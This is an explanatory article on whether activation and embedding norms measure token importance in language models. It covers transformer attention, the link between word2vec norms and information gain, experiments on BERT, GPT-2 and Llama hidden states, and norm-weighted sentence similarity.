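# Activation magnitudes as measures of token importance in language models

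## What activation norms and token importance are

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting what comes next. It computes many vectors, or lists of numbers, for each word, and an activation norm is the length of one of these vectors. Because norms take very little computation, researchers have tried using them to estimate how much a word matters, whether to explain a prediction, to weight the words of a sentence, or to choose what a model can drop from its working memory. How well this works depends on which vector they measure and how they define importance.

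### Vectors and norms

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, usually keeps a common word such as *good* whole and may split a rare one such as *zither* in two. Measuring the norm of a split word then requires choosing how to combine the norms of its pieces. The model replaces each token with a vector whose entries it learned in training. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a vector of 8,192 numbers for each (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*).

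A norm reduces such a list to one number. The L2 norm of the vector (3, −4, 12) is its ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 3 + 4 + 12 = 19. "Norm" on its own usually means L2. The choice of norm can change how vectors rank, because squaring gives extra weight to large entries. The vector (7, 7, 7) has an L1 norm of 21 and an L2 norm of about 12.1, so it ranks higher than (3, −4, 12) on L1 and lower on L2. This effect becomes extreme with massive activations, which are single entries that occur at a few token positions and are thousands of times larger than typical entries.

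An activation is a number the network computes while processing a text, so the activations for *bank* differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Older methods such as word2vec produce static word vectors, which stay the same wherever the word occurs.

### One token's path through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. As an example, we can follow the token *not* as one of these models processes the sentence *The zither music was not good*.

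The model first looks up the token's input embedding, which is its vector before the first layer. Strictly, this is a stored weight rather than an activation, since *not* gets the same input embedding in every text, but the literature on norms includes it. The original transformer multiplied the embedding by a constant and added a vector for the token's position, so the norm depends on whether it is measured before or after those steps.

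The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a running total. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector. The total after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, and "activation magnitude" most often means the norm of this hidden state.

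Inside the attention block the model multiplies each position's vector $x$ by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The query at position $i$ meets the key at position $j$ in a dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up). Dividing by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$ keeps the scores in a manageable range, and the softmax function turns them into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

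$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The block's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, passed through one more matrix:

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W^O$$

In a model that generates text, $j$ runs only over position $i$ and the positions before it. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the model adds up the heads' outputs.

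The norms of queries, keys and values affect attention differently. The dot product of a query and a key equals the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them. A longer key therefore draws more attention if it points the same way as the query, and less if it points away. A longer query makes the attention weights more uneven. A value's norm doesn't affect the weights, but it scales the value's contribution to the sum. Key norms and value norms can't be meaningfully compared, because the vectors come from different matrices and, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes, may have different numbers of entries.

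Between these blocks sits layer normalisation, a step that rescales a token's vector to a standard size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed it to make training faster and more stable. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and the shift and divides by the root mean square of the entries. For (3, −4, 12) that root mean square is about 7.5, and the result before the gain is roughly (0.40, −0.53, 1.60). Double the input to (6, −8, 24) and the result is identical.

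When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache, because it uses them again for every new token. The cache holds no queries, since old queries aren't used again. Going by the dimensions that Serret lists, the cache in Llama 3 70B takes 163,840 numbers per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens at 16 bits per number. This size is a good reason to want a quick way to tell which tokens the model can do without. In some designs, key and value norms can't be read directly from the cache. DeepSeek V2, for example, caches one compressed vector per token, shared by all heads, instead of separate keys and values.

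The phrase "the norm of a token" is ambiguous because a model computes many vectors for each token. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. For the token *not*, it produces one input embedding, 80 hidden states, 5,120 queries, 640 keys and 640 values. That makes 6,481 vectors, each of which has both an L1 and an L2 norm.

### Three meanings of importance

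"Importance" also has several meanings. Some studies use it to mean informativeness, or how much information a word carries about its context, measured from text statistics. A common measure is information gain, which compares the mix of words found around a given word with the overall mix in the language. Other studies use it to mean contribution, or how much a token changes the model's output. A third group uses it to mean plausibility, or how well a score agrees with what linguists or readers judge important.

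Informativeness, contribution to a model's output and human judgment can rank the same words differently, and each ranking can be correct because each measures something different. Suppose a classifier labels *The zither music was not good* as a negative review. *Zither* is the most informative word because it appears with a small range of words, mostly about strings and folk tunes, while *not* appears next to almost anything and ranks near the bottom. Contribution depends on the classifier. Suppose deleting *not* flips the label to positive, deleting *zither* changes nothing, and deleting *good* leaves the label negative because this classifier has learned that *not* is frequent in bad reviews. Then *not* ranks first and *good* near the bottom. Readers asked to underline the words that justify the label would probably underline *not good*, which puts both words at the top.

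Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often blur the last two of these meanings. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. A norm that picks out the same words as a linguist would is plausible, but the model may still be relying on something else.

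Informativeness also differs from contribution in scope. It describes a word across a whole body of text, whereas contribution describes one token in one sentence, for one output. An input embedding's norm can track informativeness, but it cannot by itself show that the word *not* matters in one review and has no effect in another, because the norm is the same in both.

### Reasons for and against trusting norms

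Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a token's contribution to the attention sum depends on both its attention weight and the norm, or length, of the vector that weight multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.4. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 6 adds one of length 1.2, yet attention weights alone would rank the first token higher. This matters most for attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in the text) that receive much attention but carry little meaning.

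*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) extends the argument to input embeddings. Attention mixes the vectors of all tokens, so tokens with longer embeddings should contribute more to the result. This version also assumes that long embeddings become long values, which the architecture does not guarantee. Attention sums value vectors, and the model computes these from the input embeddings using at least one learned matrix and, in most models, a normalisation step.

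Normalisation is the most obvious reason to doubt that activation norms measure token importance. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) treats it as a projection in which LayerNorm and RMSNorm both place every vector, whatever its original length, on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ before applying the learned gain. Most current models normalise just before each block, so the running total keeps its length but each block receives only a normalised copy. The original transformer normalised after each block, so the hidden state itself has the standard length, and any remaining differences in its norm come from the gain and shift.

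This doubt is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, each block adds its output to the hidden state, and an update of length 1 changes the direction of a vector of length 100 much less than that of a vector of length 2. The length of a hidden state therefore still affects how easily later layers can change it. Second, the attention block computes value vectors after its input has been normalised. Value vectors can differ in length even if all the inputs have the same length, because the value matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. A value norm therefore mostly reflects the direction of the hidden state it was computed from.

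A norm ignores a vector's direction, which also affects how much the vector matters. If the later layers use only the first two entries of a vector, then (3, −4, 12), with norm 13, has the same effect as a vector of norm 5. The vector (6, −8, 0), with norm 10, matters twice as much despite being shorter. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea. Around a given hidden state, it distinguishes output-sensitive directions, along which a small change alters the prediction, from prediction-null directions, along which it makes almost no difference. A norm includes components along both kinds of direction without separating them. The norms of individual vectors also don't account for cancellation, since two long value vectors that point in opposite directions can sum to nearly zero.

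The last doubt concerns word frequency. Training adjusts a common word's vector far more often than a rare one's, which can affect its length. Frequent words such as *the* and *was* also tend to carry little information, while rare ones are often names and technical terms. A norm could therefore correlate with importance only because both correlate with frequency, and in that case a simple word count would be just as useful and wouldn't require a neural network. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, treat frequency as a source of spurious correlations for this reason and designed experiments to remove its effect.

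### How researchers test a norm

The simplest test correlates norms with word statistics. Researchers compute the norm for every word in a vocabulary, compute a statistic such as frequency or information gain from a large body of text, and check whether the two rank the words in the same order. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The test measures only informativeness. A high correlation is also weak evidence until researchers have controlled for frequency, for instance by comparing equally common words.

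Another approach checks whether a score agrees with other scores. Comparing it with words that human annotators have marked tests plausibility. A comparison with a method meant to capture contribution is only as reliable as that method, and Ferrando and colleagues list frequent disagreement between popular methods as a known weakness. Two scores may also agree closely just because they share a flaw.

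Three of these rival scores are common. Gradient attribution scores a token by how sensitive the output is to small changes in its input vector. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real input, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two. SHAP, which is based on game theory, estimates a token's average effect on the output when that token joins different subsets of the other tokens. All three take more computation than a norm, which needs a single pass through the model. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the token's vector minus the baseline, and the popular variant *gradient × input* multiplies by the vector itself, so longer vectors tend to score higher on both, which builds in some agreement with norms.

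Removal tests intervene on the model's input or its internals. Researchers delete, mask or zero the tokens that a score ranks highest and measure how the output changes; if the score tracks contribution, the change should be large. Abbasi and colleagues use a standard summary of this kind, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve):

$$\text{AOPC}(K\%) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[f_{\hat y}(X_i) - f_{\hat y}(X_i \setminus K)\right]$$

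Here $f_{\hat y}(X_i)$ is the model's probability for its original prediction on text $i$, $X_i \setminus K$ is the same text without its top-ranked $K$ per cent of tokens, and $m$ is the number of texts. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.35, that text contributes 0.55. The reverse tests remove the lowest-ranked tokens, or keep only the highest-ranked ones, and check that the output changes little. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that such interventions can push the input outside the range of text the model normally handles and can remove useful context along with the target. *The zither music was good* is still English, but a review missing a third of its words is not, and the model may be reacting to the damage. A score should therefore at least do better than removing tokens at random. Redundancy causes a different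 error. If a review calls a film both *dreadful* and *awful*, deleting either word may change nothing, and the test will count both as unimportant.

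## Word2vec: vector norm and information gain

Word2vec is a small neural network from 2013 that learns a static vector for every word in a body of text. It slides a window over the text, and its skip-gram version learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word itself. Words with similar neighbours end up with vectors that point in similar directions. Most applications use only the direction and rescale every vector to length 1, which discards its original length, or norm. On the word2vec discussion forum, some users argued that the norm reflects only how often a word occurs, while others thought it also reflects how consistent the word's contexts are.

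### Norms in physics abstracts

Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, found evidence for the second view in the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 papers on theoretical high-energy physics. They trained 100-dimensional skip-gram vectors on this text and compared the norm of each word's vector with the word's frequency.

Eleven of the twelve months appeared in the same kind of sentence, a note on when the author presented the paper at a school or conference, and their norms tended to rise with frequency. *October* occurred 11 times and had a norm of 3.83, *March* 37 times with 4.90, and *June* 73 times with 5.95. *May* occurred 2,229 times, mostly as a verb, and had the shortest vector of the twelve, at 2.23. Schakel and Wilson attribute this to training, in which each occurrence of a word moves its vector a little. Similar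 contexts move the vector in the same direction, so the movements add up, while movements from varied contexts partly cancel.

Both effects appear across the whole vocabulary. The typical norm rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell, because very common words occur in many different contexts. *The* occurred 257,866 times and had a norm of only 1.49. Function words, such as prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions, had short vectors, and among reasonably frequent words, proper nouns were clearly separated from them. Verbs overlapped with function words, while common nouns and adjectives covered almost the whole range.

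Schakel and Wilson proposed the norm, combined with frequency, as a measure of a word's significance. Their examples show that this kind of significance is narrow, because a long vector marks a word with distinctive surroundings, which may have little to do with the main subject of the abstracts. Apart from *June*, the words with the longest vectors were *school* and *conference*, which come from the same formulaic notes. Among the frequent words, *inflation* and *holes* (as in black holes) stood out, and both belong to general relativity, a side topic in this collection. *Theory*, the most frequent content word, had a norm of 1.90.

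### Words planted in Wikipedia

In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) edited the training text so they could vary a word's frequency while holding its contexts fixed, which ordinary text doesn't allow. In 482 million words of Wikipedia, they replaced every occurrence of a chosen word, such as *squad* or *lawsuit*, with one of several invented words. The first invented word replaced about half of the occurrences, the second a quarter, and so on, so the invented words had the same contexts but very different frequencies. The vector norm rose roughly linearly with frequency, at a different rate for each original word.

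A second experiment held frequency fixed and varied the contexts. Wilson and Schakel split each chosen word into seven equally frequent invented words and scattered a growing share of their occurrences at random through the text, from none for the first to all for the seventh. The norm fell roughly linearly as that share grew. Together, the two experiments show that frequency and consistency of context affect the norm separately. This settles the forum dispute, at least for the version of word2vec Wilson and Schakel used, which predicts the middle word from its neighbours (the reverse of skip-gram).

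Wilson and Schakel also inserted a word called VOID at random positions, so that its neighbours were a sample of the language as a whole. Although VOID had no meaning, its vector had a norm of about 2.5 rather than zero, and the norm stayed near that value at different frequencies. They suggested that vectors might work better if measured from VOID instead of from zero. Measuring from VOID is also a step in the mathematical explanation of why norms track informativeness.

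### Deriving the link to information gain

Oyama and colleagues supplied the mathematics. Their measure of informativeness is the information gain of a word $w$, which is the KL divergence between the distribution of words around $w$ and the unigram distribution (the overall frequencies of words in the text):

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w'|w)\,\log\frac{p(w'|w)}{p(w')}$$

Information gain is zero for a word like VOID and large for a word with unusual neighbours. Among words with at least 10 occurrences in the text, *the* and *in* had the lowest value, 0.04. *Dicrostonyx*, a genus of lemmings, and *Stenella*, a genus of dolphins, were near the top, at more than 10.

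The derivation starts from how skip-gram trains. The network learns two vectors for each word: a word vector $u_w$, for when the word is in the middle of the window, and a context vector $v_w$, for when it is a neighbour. For every real neighbour, the training program draws $\nu$ decoys at random from a distribution $q$ that favours common words. This is called negative sampling. The network has to tell the real neighbour from the decoys using only the dot product of the two vectors. If training is perfect, its estimate that a candidate $w'$ is real equals the true probability:

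$$\frac{p(w'|w)}{p(w'|w) + \nu q(w')} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_w\cdot v_{w'}}}$$

Solving for $p(w'|w)$ gives

$$p(w'|w) = \nu\, q(w')\, e^{u_w\cdot v_{w'}}$$

so the word vector acts by raising or lowering the probability of each neighbour relative to a fixed starting distribution. Statisticians call a set of distributions with this structure an exponential family. Its general form is

$$p(w'|u) = q(w')\exp\big(u\cdot v_{w'} - \psi(u)\big)$$

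where $\psi(u)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Exponential families have a useful property. The first derivative of $\psi$ at $u$ is the average context vector under $p(\cdot|u)$, and the second derivative is a matrix $G(u)$, the covariance of the context vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. The KL divergence between two members of the family can be written exactly using $\psi$ and its first derivative. If we then approximate $\psi$ by a quadratic, the linear terms cancel and what remains is

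$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|u_1)\,\|\,p(\cdot|u_2)\big) \approx (u_1-u_2)^\top G\,(u_1-u_2)$$

The right-hand side is a squared distance between the two vectors, with each direction weighted by $G$. If all context vectors have the same component in some direction, moving $u$ in that direction changes every dot product by the same amount. $\psi$ cancels this change, so the predictions stay the same and $G$ gives the direction no weight.

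Let $u_1$ be the word's own vector $u_w$ and $u_2$ a vector $u_0$ whose predictions match the unigram distribution. The left-hand side becomes twice the information gain. Training doesn't produce $u_0$, but a planted word like VOID would have this vector, and very common words such as *the* should come close. Oyama and colleagues replace $u_0$ with $\bar u$, the frequency-weighted average of all word vectors. The unigram distribution is the same weighted average of the words' context distributions, so $\bar u$ should lie near $u_0$. They also argue formally that the resulting error becomes negligible when vectors have many entries, treating those entries as independent and random.

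Subtracting the average is called centring. The remaining step is to multiply by the square root of $G$, with $G$ computed at $u_0$, so that ordinary length takes account of the weights. Oyama and colleagues call this whitening, by analogy with a standard procedure for evening out the spread of data. The result is

$$\tilde u_w = G^{1/2}(u_w - \bar u), \qquad 2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx \|\tilde u_w\|^2$$

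The formula applies to the transformed vector. The norm of the raw vector, which most people would measure, tracks information gain only if the average vector is small and $G$ weights most directions about equally.

### An example with two contexts

Suppose a language has only two context words, equally common, with context vectors +1 and −1. Word vectors are then single numbers. The unigram distribution is (0.5, 0.5), $u_0$ is 0 and $G$ is 1, so centring and whitening change nothing.

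If a word occurs 60 per cent of the time with the first context and 40 per cent with the second, the model has to reproduce the ratio 0.6/0.4. This ratio equals $e^{2u}$, so $u = \tfrac12\ln 1.5 \approx 0.203$ and the squared norm is 0.041. The information gain is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.5) \approx 0.020$, and twice that is 0.040, which is close to the squared norm.

For a word with context probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the squared norm is 1.21, but twice the information gain is only 0.74. At (0.99, 0.01), the figures are 5.28 and 1.27. Information gain here reaches its maximum when the context is certain, while the norm can grow without limit. The norm still ranks the three words in this example correctly, even where it doesn't approximate the information gain well.

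The gap arises because the squared norm is only a quadratic approximation. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion of the Softmax Entropy* (2025) writes the KL divergence as an infinite series of cumulants, which are statistics describing a distribution's variance, skew and finer details of shape. The squared norm corresponds to the variance term alone. If we compute the series at the word's own distribution, (0.9, 0.1), the variance term gives 0.43 for twice the information gain, and adding the skew term raises this to 0.69, close to the true value of 0.74. The higher terms are too large to ignore for very informative words.

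### The text8 experiment

Oyama and colleagues tested the theory on text8, an English corpus of 17 million tokens with 254,000 distinct words. They trained 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors over 100 passes through the text, and computed information gain directly by counting which words occurred within ten positions of each other.

The squared norm of the raw vectors rose almost linearly with information gain, with an R² (the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for) of 0.831. The same norms had an R² of only about 0.4 with either the logarithm of word frequency or the entropy of a word's contexts, which measures how evenly spread the contexts are. So the norm reflects more than word frequency. However, the 0.831 figure covers only the 1,820 words with more than 1,000 occurrences, less than 1 per cent of the vocabulary, because the vectors of rarer words were unstable.

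The researchers also checked the formula itself. If it holds, the fitted line should have a slope of 1. They got 0.909 when they estimated $u_0$ from the vectors of *the*, *of* and *and*. With the average vector $\bar u$ they got 1.384, which is further from 1. The slope for raw vectors was 0.048, so a raw norm can rank words by information gain, but its size has no direct meaning.

The result also depends on long training. On a Wikipedia corpus of 2.4 billion tokens, 100 passes reproduced the linear relation and 10 passes did not. After 10 passes, words with fewer than 100 occurrences had unusually short vectors, which gave the same rise and fall that Schakel and Wilson had plotted. Oyama and colleagues attribute the rising part to unfinished training. This could also explain why Wilson and Schakel, who also made only 10 passes, found that the more frequent of the words they planted in Wikipedia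 had longer vectors. In a perfectly trained model, two words with identical contexts have identical predictions and should have equally long vectors however often they occur. Frequent words need less training. In two sets of pretrained vectors, trained for 2 and 5 passes on Wikipedia, the linear relation held for words with at least 10,000 occurrences.

### Correcting for word frequency

Rare words have high information gain partly because of chance. If a word in the two-context language occurs only ten times and has no preference for either context, its contexts will still split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. For a 7–3 split, twice the information gain is 0.16, four times the value for the word that really prefers one context 60 to 40. Real vocabularies have many thousands of possible neighbours, which makes the problem much worse.

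To estimate this error, Oyama and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of the corpus. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so any information gain that remains is due to sampling. They averaged this remaining gain over ten shuffles and subtracted the average from the original value.

Doing the same for norms would have taken too much computation, because the vectors would have to be retrained on each shuffled corpus. Instead, they grouped words of similar frequency, with at least 50 words in each group, and used the 3rd percentile of the group's squared norms as a stand-in for the squared norm of an uninformative word at that frequency. They subtracted this value from the squared norm of every word in the group, so the corrected score compares a word with others about as common as itself.

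They then tested both measures on two tasks. The first was to distinguish 10,561 proper nouns from 4,771 verbs and 2,695 adjectives. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen proper noun ranks above a randomly chosen verb or adjective, so 0.5 is chance. The second task was to identify the hypernym, or more general term, in a pair of words such as *cat* and *munchkin*. General terms occur in more varied contexts, so the word with the lower value on either measure should be the hypernym.

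| Task | Measure | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns vs verbs (AUC) | Squared norm | 0.656 | 0.842 |
| | Information gain | 0.651 | 0.826 |
| Proper nouns vs adjectives (AUC) | Squared norm | 0.626 | 0.728 |
| | Information gain | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| Hypernyms (% correct) | Squared norm | 59.48 | 68.84 |
| | Information gain | 57.15 | 64.42 |

In every row, the norm did slightly better than the quantity it is supposed to approximate. Cleaner labels might raise the proper-noun scores further, since the corpus has no capital letters and the list of proper nouns included words such as *storm*, *sale* and *comfort*.

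In the hypernym test, always choosing the more frequent word is a strong strategy, because hypernyms are usually the more common word of the pair. To remove this advantage, Oyama and colleagues scored the pairs where the hypernym is more frequent separately from those where it is less frequent, then averaged the two scores. Choosing by frequency gets 100 per cent on the first group and 0 on the second, for an average of 50. Correcting the norm lowered its accuracy on the first group from 94 to 76 per cent and raised it on the second from 25 to 62.

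However, about two thirds of the 8,158 pairs are in the first group. If every pair counts equally, the published figures average about 67 per cent for frequency, 72 per cent for the raw norm and 70 per cent for the corrected norm. The correction shows that norms carry information beyond frequency, but the raw norm is slightly better for finding hypernyms in these datasets.

In a third experiment, on keyword extraction, Oyama and colleagues ranked the words of each document by information gain multiplied by frequency, and this beat the other measures they tried on 10 of 15 datasets. The result is not evidence about norms. They treated each document as its own corpus, which is far too little text to train word vectors on, so the experiment did not use norms.

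### Final hidden states in language models

The same algebra applies to any network that ends in a softmax. A language model computes the probability of word $w'$ from its final hidden state $u$ as

$$p(w'|u) = \frac{e^{u\cdot v_{w'} + b_{w'}}}{\sum_{m} e^{u\cdot v_m + b_m}}$$

where $v_{w'}$ is the output vector of $w'$ and $b_{w'}$ a learned constant, which many models leave out. This is again an exponential family, with the constants supplying the starting distribution. After centring on the average hidden state and whitening with $G$, twice the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the unigram distribution should again be close to the squared norm.

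For skip-gram, information gain is a property of a word across a whole corpus, but here it is a property of one prediction. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, the final hidden state at *zither* encodes the model's prediction of the next word. High information gain there means that the next word is unusually predictable or that the model assigns high probability to rare words. It does not imply that *zither* itself is informative. In BERT and RoBERTa, which use context from both directions and are trained to fill in missing words, the prediction at least concerns the word at the same position.

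Oyama and colleagues ran 2,000 sentences through all four models. They doubted that any hidden state would reproduce the unigram distribution, so they took the hidden state with the lowest KL divergence as $u_0$ and used it as the reference point for all their measurements.

| Model | R², distance from $u_0$ | R², after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
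| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

They conclude that an approximately linear relation holds overall, and report cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.98 between the two sets of values. These similarities are weak support, because two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. For example, (2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.86, even though one list rises as the other falls. The R² values are a better guide, and they are low except for RoBERTa before whitening and GPT-2 after whitening. Whitening, which the theory requires, made the fit much worse for BERT and RoBERTa.

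The quadratic approximation is probably part of the reason. Language models often put most of their probability on one or two words, and the two-context example shows how inaccurate the approximation is in such cases.

Layer normalisation is another likely cause. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, collected the hidden states of each token from many sentences. In the sixth layer of BERT, the average squared norm was nearly the same for *once* (494) and *winked* (486), although *winked* is much more informative. BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each block, which limits how much individual hidden states can differ in length. GPT-2 and Llama 2 normalise before each block, but they also normalise once more before the softmax.

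The difference between the two words reappears if one averages the vectors before measuring the length. The squared norm of the average vector was 240 for *once* and 405 for *winked*, because the hidden states of *once* vary more from sentence to sentence and partly cancel. Schakel and Wilson described much the same cancelling for word2vec. However, this norm is a score for the word in general rather than for any one occurrence, and it tends to fall as the word's frequency rises, which Yamagiwa and Shimodaira did not correct for.

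The choice of $u_0$ may also matter. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for a single vector that yields the unigram distribution when multiplied by a model's output matrix. They found a good approximation in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model they examined, from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters, by fitting the output matrix to word counts without running the models. Final hidden states align strongly with this vector at the start of a passage and less so as the context becomes more informative. If the context is scrambled, they stay aligned with it.

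Modern models therefore have something close to a nonzero $u_0$. A hidden state equal to it would have a positive norm but almost no information gain, which favours measuring distance from that vector over measuring the norm. Liu and colleagues measured how far hidden states extend along its direction but did not repeat the comparison with KL divergence, so it remains unknown how much a better $u_0$ would improve the fit.

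### When long vectors belong to common words

Later work by two of the same researchers raises a more serious objection to generalising from word2vec. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue that how a model is trained determines whether long vectors belong to informative words or to common ones.

In skip-gram training, common words often appear both as real neighbours and as negative samples. The two roughly balance, so the dot product only has to reflect how much more often two words occur together than their frequencies would suggest. Informative words then get long vectors. A softmax trained to predict the next word has no negative samples. It has to give *the* a high probability in most contexts, and one way to do that is to give *the* a long output vector. Yokoi and colleagues conclude that in softmax models the longer output vectors belong to frequent, uninformative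 words, and they cite earlier studies of language models that found this pattern. This argument concerns word vectors in the output matrix, so it doesn't contradict the extension to hidden states, but it does mean that the word2vec result can't be assumed to hold for a language model's word vectors.

For models of the skip-gram type, Yokoi and colleagues support the original theory and refine it. Their version swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence and computes a separate matrix $G$ for each word. It still drops every term beyond the quadratic, which they list as a limitation. For vectors that don't follow the theory, they propose weighting each word by its frequency when centring and whitening. On the 500 most frequent words in GloVe, another set of static vectors, this made norms rise with the negative logarithm of word frequency, whereas ordinary whitening did not. This result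 is weaker than the one for text8 because it shows only that rarer words have longer vectors. The practical benefit was clearer on a standard test of sentence similarity, where frequency-weighted whitening raised word2vec's score from 57.0 to 66.5, while ordinary whitening lowered it slightly. Yokoi and colleagues also see indirect support for the theory in contrastive sentence encoders, which give more weight to informative words.

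The pattern for parts of speech also appears outside word2vec. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) reports norms for the 10,000 most frequent words of the Brown Corpus, using static vectors extracted from a sentence encoder. Proper nouns had the highest average norm, and common nouns were also near the top. Frequency explains some of this but far from all of it, since the rank correlation between norm and rarity was 0.49.

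Many smaller recent language models use a single matrix both to look up input embeddings and to compute the output, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots norm against frequency for tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, early in training. In the tied version, norms rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, much like the curve from the physics abstracts. The untied version's output matrix showed the same curve, but its input embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values, and nearly all had norms between 0.8 and 1.0.

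Lopardo and colleagues explain this by measuring where the training signal comes from. During the first 1,000 steps, about 70 per cent of the signal reaching a tied matrix came from its role in the output. The norm of an input embedding in a tied model may therefore mostly reflect the token's role as a prediction. This could be a problem for methods such as NormXLogit that use the norm to measure how much the token matters as input.

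## Sentence encoders and text retrieval: norms as word weights

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a single vector is to average the vectors of its words. Programs compare two sentences by taking the cosine between their averages. Words with longer vectors have more influence on the average's direction. If one word has the vector (4, 0) and another (0, 1), the average is (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the longer vector and 0.24 with the shorter one. If norms track information gain, as Oyama and colleagues derived for skip-gram, averaging automatically gives informative words more weight.

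### Word rotator's distance

*Word Rotator's Distance* (Yokoi et al., 2020) tested whether this hidden weighting helps. It compared sentence vectors built from the original word vectors with those built from word vectors rescaled to length 1, using STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. Without the norms, the correlation with human ratings (multiplied by 100) fell from 72.4 to 63.2 for word2vec and from 70.4 to 56.3 for fastText, another set of static vectors. For pairs of single words, cosine similarity, which ignores norms, usually matched human ratings best. The paper therefore treats a vector's norm as the word's weight and its direction as the word's meaning.

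Word mover's distance, a method from 2015, mixes the two. It treats each word of a sentence as a pile of earth and computes the cheapest way to move one sentence's piles onto the other's. All piles in a sentence are the same size, and the cost of moving earth between two words is the straight-line distance between their vectors. That distance depends on both norms as well as the angle:

$$\|w-w'\|^2 = (\|w\|-\|w'\|)^2 + 2\,\|w\|\,\|w'\|\,(1-\cos(w,w'))$$

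In word2vec, *noodle* is closer in direction to *pho*, a Vietnamese noodle soup, than to *snack*, with cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) of 0.43 and 0.58. The straight-line distances, 3.52 and 3.39, reverse the order. The published distances imply norms of about 3.1 for *noodle*, 3.2 for *snack* and 4.2 for *pho*. The longer vector of *pho* increases its straight-line distance from *noodle*, which makes the two words look less similar than they are.

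Word rotator's distance separates the two roles. The size of each pile is the word's norm divided by the sum of the norms in its sentence, and the cost of moving earth is the cosine distance. If $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from word $i$ of one sentence to word $j$ of the other, the distance is

$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(w_i, w'_j)\big), \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{\|w_i\|}{Z}, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{\|w'_j\|}{Z'}$$

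where $Z$ and $Z'$ are the two sums of norms.

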